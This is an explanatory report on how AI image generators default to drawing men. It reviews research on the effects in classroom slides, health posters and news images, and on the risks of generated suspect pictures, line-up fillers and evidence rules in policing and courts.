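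Men were not generally overrepresented. The male share was 42% for Midjourney, 48% for Meta, 49% for Adobe and 55% for Bing, compared with 52% among real patients with these diseases. But Adobe and Meta produced images of both men and women with prostate cancer, premenstrual syndrome and eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Midjourney made some of the same mistakes. The overall shares don't show these errors, because images of men with eclampsia offset images of women with prostate cancer.

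A picture of a woman with prostate cancer can be accurate, because a trans woman can have the disease. But it would misinform students if it were the only example on a slide about who gets prostate cancer.

Wiegand and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few pictures of real patients, and speculate that developers' efforts to show both sexes equally may have caused some of the errors. If so, a correction that improves pictures of doctors could make pictures of patients worse. A lecturer would have to check pictures of patients disease by disease. In this study, only Meta's images of multiple sclerosis and liver cirrhosis were accurate on age, sex and race or ethnicity together.

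### What is known about the effect on learners

There is little direct evidence that generated pictures change pupils' or students' interest in a subject. In-Mind's *Blaming the biased bot* likewise says that researchers know much more about what AI models produce than about how the results affect users in general.

In *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence*, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) audited AI-generated images and studied people's reactions to them. Portraits of people in science and technology professions showed almost only white men, many of them older. Weinmann and colleagues, two of whom carried out the audit, report that it used only Midjourney, with data from 2023. The results may therefore not describe current models.

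The experiment tested whether 495 participants judged pictures differently when they believed AI had made them. Participants saw less bias in pictures of college students when the researchers introduced the pictures as AI-generated. Introducing pictures of older people this way did not reduce the bias participants saw, and it increased their moral outrage.

For teaching, the experiment suggests that labelling a picture as AI-generated will not reliably make viewers more alert to a skew, and may sometimes make them less alert. The experiment measured perceived bias and outrage, so it does not show whether the pictures affect learning, career plans or a sense of belonging. The pictures showed college students, but the result is not specifically about how students respond to them. *Does AI appear fairer than it actually is*, a bidt post about a related German research project, reports that people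 tend to see AI as fairer than human creators but also think its output deserves closer scrutiny.

Parker, Larkin and Cockburn (2018), in *Gender Bias in Medical Images*, randomly assigned 456 anatomy students to see one of two sets of 24 textbook images for 96 seconds. One set showed stereotyped scenes, such as men playing football and women breastfeeding. The other showed organs, bones and muscles with no visible gender. The students then sorted words on a computer, pairing male and female pronouns with terms from sports medicine and reproductive health. Slower responses to pairings that went against the stereotype indicated a stronger implicit association.

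The slowdown was 36 milliseconds longer after the stereotyped images than after the neutral ones, or 43 after adjustment for age, gender and degree programme. The effect was small, about 0.3 standard deviations, and the students' stated attitudes did not change significantly. The test came straight after the pictures and used the same themes of sport and reproduction, so the result may reflect a brief reminder more than a lasting change. The experiment also compared images of stereotyped people with images of no people, so it did not test whether a set of male scientists has a different effect from a mixed set.

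Other studies measured interest or engagement but did not use generated pictures. *Science and Math Interest and Gender Stereotypes* surveyed 364 young visitors to science centres, zoos and aquariums in the US and UK. Girls reported more interest in maths after talking to a female educator than after talking to a male one, but their interest in science did not depend on the educator's gender. Talking to a real person is a much stronger experience than seeing a face on a slide.

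*More than a token photo* (Costello, Driessen and colleagues, 2025) compared the effect of seeing a scientist's photograph with that of also learning about their life. More than 3,700 biology students at 36 US institutions worked on exercises based on the research of real scientists from under-represented groups. Some students saw only the scientist's name and pronouns, some also saw a photograph, and some saw photographs and an interview about the scientist's life and obstacles. Engagement increased mainly because of the personal information, especially among students who related to the scientist. This suggests that adding a picture of a woman may have little effect by itself, but the study had no version with only white men, so it cannot show the effect of an all-male set.

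### A slide set with ten male scientists

Suppose a teacher preparing a lesson on careers in science asks an image generator for "a scientist at work" ten times and gets ten men. The set is skewed compared with an equal split of men and women, and probably compared with workforce statistics too. Even if 70% of scientists were men, a random group of ten would be all male only about 3% of the time.

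Replacing one picture is the quickest change, but if all ten pictures show men, this leaves nine men and one woman, which could make the woman look like an exception. It works better when only one picture is wrong, such as a picture of a man on a slide about eclampsia.

To balance the set, the teacher could request five women and five men, since recent models usually follow a stated gender. *Gender Stereotypes in Science Education Resources* (2016) found that online teaching materials showed more men in science professions and more women as teachers. It argues for a more balanced mix, even if the pictures match the real workforce, so that children see scientists of both genders. The teacher would also need to check what everyone is doing, because a set with equal numbers could still show the men running experiments while the women take notes.

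The words on the slides also affect children's impressions of who does a job. In languages with gendered job titles, using both the masculine and feminine forms makes those impressions more balanced, according to Science in School's *Does language and consequently LLMs amplify gender stereotypes*.

A teacher whose slides show ten named scientists cannot change anyone's gender, but can choose other scientists or explain why women are missing. Real scientists also have life stories the teacher can tell, which generated ones lack. Henri and colleagues added researchers' full names and photographs to slides that already cited their work, which takes little preparation. Many students considered this good teaching, and some said it had changed their view of diversity in science. The study did not measure whether more of them wanted a scientific career.

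The teacher could also keep the ten pictures of men for a lesson on AI. Hartley and Fisher suggest using generated images of doctors to prompt discussion. *Seeing ourselves in anatomy* (2026) describes a UK course that uses the study of 6,044 textbook images in a similar way, asking students whose bodies they are studying and whose are missing. Pupils could guess the result for scientists before they see it, run the prompt again and choose a baseline. They could also work out how much can be learned from ten pictures. The 95% confidence interval for ten men out of ten runs from 72% to 100%, which excludes an even split, but the model could still draw men every time or only 80% of the time.

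That lesson needs time and a teacher who explains the skew. In a lecture on photosynthesis, students would just see ten pictures of male scientists. For most lessons, a balanced set that includes some real scientists is the better choice, and the original ten can be saved for a class on AI. The teacher would still need to check the rest of the course, because one balanced lesson does little if all the other slides show men.

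## What does a male default mean in news, health campaigns and other public communication?

Most people see a picture in a news story or on a poster briefly, without a teacher to explain it or other pictures to balance it. They can still infer from it whom an event or illness affects, who should act and whom the message is for. A safety leaflet may say only that "someone" has collapsed and "a passer-by" should call an ambulance, but its picture has to show particular people in both roles.

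Döring, Le and Shevtsova (2026) call such pictures informational images. AI-generated ones now appear in news, advertising, science communication, teaching material and social media posts, where audiences expect pictures to represent reality. Döring and colleagues count 20 studies in health communication alone in which people labelled AI-generated images by hand. These studies describe the pictures, so they can't show how the public responds to them.

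### One picture, many viewers

If a model draws men in 70% of its pictures of "a commuter", people who each generate their own picture will see a mixture of men and women. But if a news site generates one picture for a story that a million people read, there is a 70% chance that they all see a man. A newsroom checking itself for a male default therefore needs to count the men and women in the pictures it has published over several months.

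Döring and colleagues warn that an even split between men and women can hide a real inequality, so it is not always the right target. A generated picture of equal numbers of male and female professors might suit a story about a new library, but it could mislead readers of a story about how few women become professors.

### Who is in danger and who helps

In *EmergencyBias*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied scenes like those in news reports and safety campaigns. They used seven models to generate 4,200 pictures of six emergencies: a drowning, a fall on an underground platform, a fall in a city street, an apartment fire, a car accident and a flood. The prompts described the event and asked for the reaction of a "nearby person", without saying whether that person helped. Some prompts left the bystander's demographics open, while others specified gender, age or region. The researchers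 also generated 1,050 pictures of matching everyday scenes.

When the prompt left demographics open, 85.7% of the people in danger and 69.0% of the nearest bystanders were men. A stereotype of men rescuing helpless women would have produced mostly female victims, so a broad male default explains this result better. The result also shows that a high male share doesn't necessarily flatter men, since most of the people shown drowning or lying injured were men.

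The gender split deviated from even by an average of 27.3 percentage points in emergencies and 15.5 in everyday scenes. This score doesn't show which gender was overrepresented, so the everyday figure could mean about 65% men or about 65% women.

Individual models scored from 9.3 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image to about 45 for FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image-2512. Their average was 29.4, only slightly above the 27.3 for all the pictures together. If several models had leaned strongly towards women, they would have offset much of the others' male skew and left the combined score well below the average, so most of the models must have drawn mainly men. The models therefore seem to differ less on emergencies than on portraits of "a person", for which some draw almost only men and others almost only women.

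Labelling errors could account for part of the male majority. Three vision-language models labelled the pictures by majority vote, and such models tend to label a figure "male" when it is hard to make out, as someone half under water may be. Tang and colleagues compared the labels with those of human annotators on 400 pictures, but the 88% agreement they report is for behaviour, such as posture, rather than gender. If the models had labelled 30% of the women as men and 2% of the men as women, the corrected male share would still be 82% for people in danger but only 57% for bystanders, so the finding about people in danger is more secure.

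Comparing the pictures with an even split also doesn't show how far they depart from reality. If most people who drown or have car accidents are men, a male majority among the victims would be partly accurate. It is also unclear how well the victims' ages match reality. Only 7.9% of the people in danger were older adults, although two of the six emergencies were falls.

Tang and colleagues also found that when prompts specified a characteristic of the bystander, 61.5% of the men pictured helped, for example by reaching out or calling for assistance, compared with 55.6% of the women. The difference was largest for physical intervention. The gap also varied by model. In Seedream 5's pictures, one gender helped about 2.6 times as often as the other, although the published score does not show which.

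A campaign could therefore show equal numbers of men and women and still suggest that men should step in while women watch. The researchers trained a short addition to the prompt on pictures in which men and women behaved similarly, and it reduced the gap in helping by 78% with FLUX.1-dev but only 16% with Qwen-Image-2512.

### How photographs affect people's judgements

Most research on how skewed sets of pictures affect viewers uses ordinary photographs. For *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) analysed more than a million images from Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb, including the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" and "neighbour". They placed each category on a scale from −1 (only women) to 1 (only men). The Google images averaged 0.14, or about 57% men, while a comparable measure for news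 text averaged 0.03. *Online images are making gender bias worse, research shows* (Fox, 2024) reports that men also dominated the images for "colleague" and "friend".

Guilbeault and colleagues then ran an experiment with 423 people in the United States. In one group, each participant searched Google for pictures of 22 occupations. In another, each participant searched for descriptions of 22 occupations in news text. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. All participants rated which gender they associated with each occupation, on the same scale from −1 to 1.

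The picture group's ratings were 0.06 further from neutral than either other group's. If the scale is read as a share of men, this is like a move from 60% to 63%. The text group did not differ significantly from the control group. Adding a picture to an article can therefore introduce a gender association that the text avoids.

The pictures strengthened associations with women too. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group. The experiment therefore shows that pictures can strengthen a job's existing gender association, but not that they make people think of men regardless of the job.

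Fox reports that the effect lasted three days, but this applies only to a separate test of how quickly participants paired men with science and women with the liberal arts. Right after the searches, the picture group showed a stronger bias than the control group, but not significantly stronger than the text group. Three days later, only the picture group still differed from the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive. They did not repeat the occupation ratings after three days, so it is unclear whether the effect on those ratings lasted.

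Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched Google Images for the word "person" in the local language, in 37 countries in August 2021 and 52 that November. Men made up about 90% of the people in the November results for Hungary and Turkey, half in Iceland and Finland, and 30% in Belgium. Men's share tended to be higher in countries with more gender inequality.

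The researchers then tested whether such differences could influence decisions. They showed 130 people in the United States made-up search pages for four jobs that few Americans know, such as "peruker", a maker of wigs. The pages used real photographs, with either 90% men or equal numbers of men and women. When asked who was more likely to do the job, participants chose a woman 31% of the time after seeing the mostly male pages and 58% after seeing the balanced ones.

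Participants had leaned towards men before they saw any pictures. This tendency stayed about the same after they saw the mostly male pages and reversed after they saw the balanced ones. Participants also chose between a male and a female applicant for each job. Judging from the reported test statistics, they picked the woman about 39% of the time after the mostly male pages and 64% after the balanced ones.

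These differences are large, but participants knew almost nothing else about the jobs, so effects are probably smaller for familiar jobs. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites a 2015 study by Kay in which image search results shifted people's estimates of the gender split in occupations by about 7%. Vlasceanu and Amodio measured the effects right after a single viewing. They suggest repeated exposure could have a cumulative effect, but did not test this.

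### Experiments with generated pictures

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of a financial manager, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. Participants saw these pictures in sets of three for 1.5 seconds at a time, about as long as people typically look at an image on a phone. Before and after viewing them, participants repeatedly chose which of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager.

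Participants chose the white man 32.4% of the time before they saw the generated pictures and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the groups was moderate, at 0.46 standard deviations.

The experiment measured race and gender together. The combined share of choices for white, Asian and Black men rose from 53.7% to 58.4%, an increase of 4.7 percentage points. White men accounted for all of the increase, as the shares for Asian and Black men fell slightly. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the effect lasted.

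In the other experiment with generated pictures, AlDahoul and colleagues found that seeing six pictures of men raised people's estimates of the share of men in a profession. Participants judged the age, gender and race of each person before giving their estimates, so they probably paid more attention to gender than someone scrolling through the news would. Labelling the pictures as AI-generated made no significant difference, so labels may do little to reduce the influence of news pictures.

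Both experiments concerned who does a job. Their results may not apply to views about who is at risk of an illness or who should help in an emergency, because people may form those partly from personal experience.

### Showing a skew in one face

Newspapers and museums that want to explain a male default have a communication problem of their own, since many readers will skip a table of percentages. Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, offer a way to summarise a model's output in one portrait:

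1. An image generator produces many portraits from a short prompt, such as "a doctor".
2. Software finds the facial features in each portrait and discards those that face too far to one side.
3. It rotates and resizes the remaining portraits so that the eyes are always in the same place.
4. For each point in the picture, it takes the median colour across all the portraits. The result is a single composite face.

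The researchers applied this to 40 social roles and occupations with Stable Diffusion XL. Face-analysis software classified only six of the composites as women, including the nurse, the receptionist and the orphan.

Ding and colleagues tested how well the composite portraits inform the public by showing 291 people in the United States either the portraits or a table of results. Both sets of participants recognised the biases about equally well and became similarly less likely to believe that AI treats groups equally. But those who saw the portraits spent an average of 56 seconds on them, compared with 83 seconds for the table.

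The composites don't show how large a skew is. A model that draws 65% men and one that draws 95% men could both produce a male composite. If a model drew 65% men for every role, all 40 composites might look male, so six female composites out of 40 don't mean that 15% of the original portraits showed women. A caption giving the percentage of men in the original portraits would show the size of the skew.

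Ding and colleagues also warn that the composites could reinforce stereotypes if they circulate without an explanation. Someone who sees only a male face labelled "a doctor" on social media gets the same message they would from any other picture of a male doctor.

### A heart-attack poster showing a man

Suppose a health service asks an image generator for a poster of a person having a heart attack and gets a middle-aged man clutching his chest. If the 86% male rate that Tang and colleagues found for people in danger applied here, four separately generated posters would all show men about 55% of the time.

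The share of men in a campaign's images depends on whom researchers count. Döring and colleagues describe a labelling scheme that can record the gender of either the main person or everyone in an image. If every poster in a heart attack campaign shows a male patient and a woman calling an ambulance, men are 100% of the main people but 50% of all the people shown. The second figure looks balanced, although the campaign never shows a woman having a heart attack.

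Showing men more often than women is a separate problem from giving women a message they may not apply to themselves. A woman who sees a man on a heart attack poster may learn to call an ambulance if her husband has chest pain, yet not consider that she could have a heart attack too. This could happen even in a balanced campaign if that poster is the only one she sees. A campaign could also show mostly men without this effect if its text made clear that women are at risk too.

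*Impact of the "Warning Signs Campaign" on Characteristics of Patients* describes an Australian campaign that ran flyers and radio and television advertisements at intervals between 2009 and 2013. The campaign aimed to help people recognise the symptoms of a heart attack and call an ambulance quickly. A woman may need to recognise those symptoms in herself as well as in someone else.

Direct evidence that women discount a poster because it shows a man is hard to find. The closest studies are heart attack surveys, which did not test pictures. In a European survey, *Gender and Social Inequalities in Awareness of Coronary Artery Disease*, 57.6% of women and 54.4% of men said they would call the emergency services if they had a heart attack. In *Knowledge of myocardial infarction symptoms and perceptions of self-risk in Tanzania*, a survey of 718 people, about 28% of both women and men thought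 they might have a heart attack one day. Neither result suggests that women see heart attacks as less relevant to them than men do, but women could still discount a poster that shows a man.

An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning people to see a poster with a male patient, a female patient or both, with everything else kept the same. Researchers would ask them how likely they are to have a heart attack and what they would do if they felt chest pain. The study would need to include men, because a poster showing a woman might make men less likely to think the message applies to them. Researchers should also ask again some weeks later, since people may see a poster long before they need its advice.

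Until such evidence exists, the health service could print one version with a male patient and one with a female patient, and display both in the same places. This costs little and is reasonable whether or not the effect turns out to be real. If there is room for only one picture, the service could state in large type that heart attacks affect women and men. A poster about prostate cancer screening would not need a second version, since its message is mainly for men.

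## What does a male default mean in police and court work?

A heart attack poster can show any adult, because anyone might have a heart attack. A police picture of a robbery suspect is meant to show one particular person. If the witness couldn't tell whether the robber was a man and an image generator draws a man anyway, the picture presents the robber as male without evidence.

Fidelity applies to each picture separately, so the generator's overall male share makes no difference to it. Suppose men commit 75% of a certain type of robbery. When witnesses can't tell the robber's sex, a generator that always draws men will get the sex right 75% of the time. One that draws men 75% of the time, to match the statistics, will be right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), and one that draws equal numbers of men and women will be right half the time. Balancing the output helps in a textbook,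 but here it would produce more pictures of the wrong sex than always drawing men. None of the three generators uses any information about the actual robber.

### Where a default could enter

Witnesses usually say whether an offender was a man or a woman, so the sex shown in a suspect picture normally comes from them. The model's male default matters when the witness couldn't tell, for example because the offender wore a mask or was seen only from behind in the dark. It also matters when an officer knows the sex but types only "the suspect". The witness may have a male default too. Brielmann and colleagues found that people tend to call ambiguous figures male, so a witness who saw a hooded figure might say "he" without having seen anything that indicated a man.

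Forensic anthropologists can often estimate the sex of unidentified adult remains from the skeleton, especially the pelvis, and DNA testing usually gives a definite answer. A male default could affect the picture when the bones are a child's, which differ little between the sexes, or when they are too damaged for either method. Even when the sex is identified correctly, it may not match how the person lived. If a trans woman's skeleton leads to a picture of a man, her friends may not recognise her.

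Reconstructions shown in court usually include a defendant and a victim whose sex is known, so the risk from a male default lies in how it depicts people nobody has identified. If a witness saw "someone" run from a burning building, a generated video of a man running adds a detail the witness did not give. That detail would favour the prosecution if the defendant is a man and the defence if the defendant is a woman.

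A photographic line-up places the suspect among fillers, who are people the police know to be innocent. *Expanding the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Photographic Eyewitness Lineups*, a Michigan Technology Law Review article, explains that officers could generate filler faces from the witness's description of the culprit. The police know the suspect's sex, but the description might not mention it. If a generator drew men 70% of the time from such a description, a female suspect would be the only woman among six faces in about 17% of line-ups. An officer would surely notice that. It would be easier to miss that fillers of the right sex all look younger or more groomed than the suspect, which would also make the suspect stand out.

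Research on generated fillers has only begun. MTLR describes a study by Greenspan and Bergold in which people largely failed to tell real from generated faces in sample line-ups, but all the faces were of white men. According to SmarterArticles' *Too Average to Be Real* (2026), a team led by the psychologist Curt Carlson at East Texas A&M University won a $100,000 grant in September 2026 to study generated fillers with eye-tracking glasses. Carlson worries about placing a real suspect's photograph among artificial faces.

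### Why a drawn man is not evidence of a man

A likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should shift belief between two explanations. Here the evidence is that the picture shows a man:

LR = *P*(picture shows a man | offender was a man) / *P*(picture shows a man | offender was a woman)

Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio above 1 makes a male offender more likely, a ratio below 1 makes a female offender more likely, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

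Suppose the witness couldn't tell the offender's sex and gave no other clue to it, and the generator draws men 90% of the time from descriptions like this one. Because the prompt contains no information about the offender's sex, the probability of a picture of a man is 90% whether the offender was a man or a woman. The ratio of those two probabilities is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the picture doesn't change the odds. If 75% of such offenders are men, the chance that this one is a man is still 75% after someone sees the picture. The strength of the default doesn't affect this result, and a picture of a woman would also leave the chance at 75%.

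A witness's own impression, unlike an image model's default, is evidence of the offender's sex because it depends on who was there. Suppose that witnesses with a poor view say "a man" for 90% of male offenders and 20% of female ones. That answer is then 4.5 times as likely if the offender was male, so it raises the odds of a male offender from 3:1 to 13.5:1, or a 93% chance.

Real descriptions often contain indirect clues to a person's sex, such as height. If the reported height is five times as common among men as among women, the odds that the person is a man rise from 3:1 to 15:1, or 94%. The generator may also draw a man more often when given that height, but the picture adds no evidence beyond the description. A detective who counts the height and then treats the picture as a second source of equal weight would be counting the same observation twice, and would reach 75:1, or almost 99%.

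A composite sketch is a picture of an offender built from a witness's account. In *The Possibility of Using Artificial Intelligence in the Process of Composite Sketching*, Kagan (2025) takes a compatible view, endorsing the idea from forensic theory that the sketch is a material copy of the witness's memory trace. If the witness doesn't remember the offender's sex, there is no memory of it for the sketch to copy.

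Viewers may still treat the picture as informative. Someone who goes from 75% to 99% sure that the suspect is a man after seeing it has moved from odds of 3 to 1 to odds of 99 to 1, as if the picture had a likelihood ratio of 33. It would take an experiment to find out how far real viewers would move. The experts who worry about realistic suspect pictures give reasons to expect overconfidence, but they have not measured it.

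### "The offender was probably a man anyway"

In this example, guessing that the offender is male would be right three times out of four, which is a serious objection. If detectives have time to follow only a few leads, it may be sensible to begin with men. But they can make that choice using the 75% figure, which they had before anyone made a picture. The figure also shows that a quarter of such offenders are women, which a picture of a man leaves out.

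In 100 cases like this one, a generator that always drew men would show the wrong sex in 25, all of them cases with a female offender. In those cases, a neighbour who saw a woman in the right jacket that evening might not call the police, and men who resemble the invented face could come under suspicion.

The 75% figure may not apply to cases in which the witness couldn't tell the offender's sex. Crime statistics on sex depend on someone having identified the offender or seen enough to tell, so the share of women may be different in the remaining cases. A picture can't show whether it is.

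The same reasoning would justify adding almost any common feature. If most offenders in a town had brown hair, brown hair would usually be a correct guess, but few people would accept adding it to a witness's description.

### Suspect pictures in Goodyear, Arizona

In 2025, police in Goodyear, a suburb of Phoenix, published two pictures of suspects made with ChatGPT, one after an attempted kidnapping in April and one after a shooting in November. A law professor who studies AI in policing knew of no other US department doing this, according to PetaPixel's *Arizona Police Department Start Releasing AI-Generated Image of Suspects* (2025). The department's sketch artist, Officer Mike Bonasera, got the idea from putting one of his own drawings into the software. "It made my jaw drop," he said in KJZZ's *Goodyear is one of the first police departments to use AI* (2025).

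Goodyear's police artist still conducts a full interview and draws the suspect by hand, and uses AI only to make the drawing look more realistic, according to a police spokesperson quoted in Phoenix New Times' *Goodyear police are using AI for suspect sketches. Experts have doubts*. Both pictures carried a disclaimer that the image was AI-generated and "does not depict a real person".

*Ariz. Police Department Using Artificial Intelligence-Generated Images to Help Catch Suspects* (2025) summarises Bonasera's interview with *The Washington Post*. He makes the realistic version with the witness present, adjusts it as they respond and publishes it only with their approval. He had permission from his superiors and the Maricopa County Attorney's Office. The police use the pictures to generate leads, not as grounds for an arrest. Bonasera argues that most people now ignore pencil drawings, and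 says the April picture brought a "deluge of tips". Both cases were still open in December 2025.

Critics object mainly to how realistic the pictures look. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, told Phoenix New Times that the vagueness of a sketch is an advantage, because it may be the best that memory can provide. Nathan Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union expects people to take a drawing "with a grain of salt" but to trust something that looks like a photograph. He worries more about a picture with several small errors that nobody notices than about one that is obviously wrong. Garrett considers some other police uses of AI worse, such as generating a face from a DNA sample, because Goodyear's pictures at least start from what someone saw.

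Nothing suggests that ChatGPT chose the gender in either case, since the police said they were looking for men and the April picture had a thick moustache. But the method would be risky with a witness who couldn't tell the suspect's gender. A pencil drawing can leave a hooded face vague, whereas a photorealistic version has to fill it in, which is the same underspecification problem. Witnesses can reject a nose that contradicts their memory, but their approval offers little protection against errors in details they never saw.

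A model can also add details when it starts from an existing image. In September 2025, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to "enhance" a picture of a shooting suspect. PolitiFact found that Grok had produced a different person and changed the design on his shirt. A sheriff's office in Utah shared one of the results as a "much clearer image", then corrected the post.

### How IdentiFace handles missing detail

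Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IdentiFace*, designed a system specifically for suspect faces. It tackles underspecification by asking for more than a written description, and the variation between runs by repeating the process:

1. The witness or police supply a very blurred camera image of the face, a rough sketch and a written description.
2. The system generates a face from all three.
3. Face-recognition software finds the most similar real face in a database and displays it next to the generated one.
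4. The witness accepts the result, undoes it or marks a region, such as the mouth, and describes how to change it.

The extra information made a large difference. An off-the-shelf generator given only a written description produced a face that led to the right person in 0.6% of tests on celebrity photographs. One version of IdentiFace succeeded in 49% of tests on its first attempt and 72% after repeated edits, and another reached 84%. However, a program made the edits in these tests, and it could undo any change that made the face less like the correct one, whereas a real witness has no correct image to check against.

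The test with people had a similar limitation. Volunteers succeeded in 20 of 24 attempts, but they could see a photograph of the person whose face they were trying to recreate. The test did not cover what happens when people remember only part of a face.

The first section of the written description covers gender, age and ethnicity. Liu and colleagues trained the system on excerpts of these descriptions, all of which included that section. If a witness left gender blank, the system would receive a kind of description it had not trained on. It would still have to draw a face, and the blurred image and sketch might not contain enough information to determine the person's gender.

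The database search could then make a wrong guess more convincing. If the system drew a man, the closest match would probably also be a man, and the witness would see a photograph of a real person. Getting the same match repeatedly would not show that it was correct, because in the volunteers' failed attempts the search kept returning the same wrong person.

Other prototypes also take the suspect's gender as an input. The descriptions used in *Gen-AI Police Sketches with Stable Diffusion* (Contreras, Fidalgo and colleagues, 2025), a student project at Harvard, begin with a slot for the suspect's demographics. A required field like this could lead an unsure witness to guess. When two developers built a sketch program with DALL-E 2 at a hackathon in 2022, AI researchers warned that such tools could worsen gender and racial biases already present in witnesses' descriptions (Xiang, 2023, *Developers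 Created AI to Generate Police Sketches. Experts Are Horrified*).

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Contreras and colleagues measured how often their systems draw men when the witness doesn't specify gender, so the size of any male default in these tools is unknown. Figures for "a person" vary too widely between models to estimate it. Liu and colleagues may already have useful data from a test in which they replaced every description with "The photo of a face." and reported how often the results matched the right person. Counting how many women were drawn as men in that test would give a first estimate, although the sketches and blurred images came from the real faces and so contained clues to gender.

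### What the rules of evidence cover

US federal courts have no rule written specifically for AI-generated evidence. Under Rule 702, which governs expert testimony, an expert who relies on AI must show that the method is reliable. The rules leave a gap for other witnesses. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out, in an article presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

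A proposed Rule 707 would fill this gap by applying the standards for experts to AI output that a party offers without an expert. It was open to public comment until February 2026. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the advisory committee decided in May not to recommend action and redrafted the rule. In June, the committee above it agreed to send the proposal back for further study, according to the law firm Proskauer. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* mentions a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

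The redraft would require AI evidence to rest on "sufficient facts or data" and would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system. A gender that the generator supplied on its own should fail the first requirement. But the draft defines AI as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" and doesn't mention content such as pictures, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers a generated image of a suspect. Bellin proposes treating AI statements as hearsay instead, like a witness's report of what another person said. The committee doubted that the hearsay rule fits, because nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

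A reconstruction that only illustrates testimony falls under a different federal rule, Rule 107, in force since December 2024. The rule allows such aids unless the danger of misleading the jury or a similar harm substantially outweighs their usefulness. A defence lawyer could object under this rule that a generated figure shows a man when the witness did not specify the person's gender.

An Arizona ruling from September 2026 suggests that labelling a generated image may not be enough to make its use in court fair. In *State v. Horcasitas*, a manslaughter victim's family showed the sentencing judge an AI video in which the dead man appeared to forgive his killer. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) reports that the appeals court upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. The victim's sister had imagined the words, and the video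 presented them as his. The court held that this was still a problem even though everyone knew the video was artificial. The case concerned a victim's statement at sentencing, not a picture of a crime, so it sets no rule for suspect pictures. Still, a suspect picture has a similar fault if it presents a man's face as part of a witness's account when the witness never saw one.

In the European Union, the evidence a criminal court may use depends mostly on national law. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes some police systems as high-risk, including those for evaluating the reliability of evidence, but does not list generators of suspect pictures. It requires deepfakes to be disclosed, except where the law authorises their use for investigating crime. National law may also contain few rules on suspect pictures. Kagan notes that Poland's criminal procedure code neither defines composite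 sketches nor sets out how to make them, although legal scholars accept that a sketch can accompany a warrant when there is no photograph.

### Safeguards

The easiest safeguard is a complete record: the witness's own words, the exact prompt and any edited version of it, the name and version of the model, and every picture it produced, including the rejected ones. With this record, a defence lawyer could check whether the witness ever mentioned a man and could run the prompt again. If 99 of 100 new pictures showed men although the prompt contained no clue to sex, the generator would be the likely reason the original picture showed a man. Prosecutors are already concerned about disclosure when police use AI in written reports. Grigg (2026), in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, reports on an email about this that the Maricopa County Attorney's Office sent to police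 agencies.

Police can also mark the details that no evidence supports. In its disclaimer, Goodyear told viewers that the face belonged to nobody, but not which features came from the witness. Police could add to the caption, "The witness could not tell whether this person was a man or a woman." But captions have limits, as AlDahoul and colleagues found with labels for AI-generated pictures.

The police could make the uncertainty harder to miss by publishing pictures of a man and a woman of the same build in the same jacket, which would discourage viewers from ruling out either. But both faces would be invented, and each might resemble an innocent person. Two pictures of equal size could also suggest that a man and a woman are equally likely when they are not. A silhouette avoids inventing a face, but people tend to see silhouettes as male.

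Police can directly check whether a line-up is fair before the witness sees it. They give the witness's description to people who know nothing about the case and ask them to pick out the suspect. In a fair line-up of six, about one in six of these people should succeed. If many more do, something about the fillers makes the suspect stand out, and the police should replace the fillers.

When the witness can describe neither the face nor the sex, it is usually best not to make a picture of a person, because a face that nobody described can only attract tips about people who happen to look like it. The police can instead publish the offender's height, the direction they ran and a photograph of a similar jacket. This may attract less attention, and attracting attention was Bonasera's reason for using AI.
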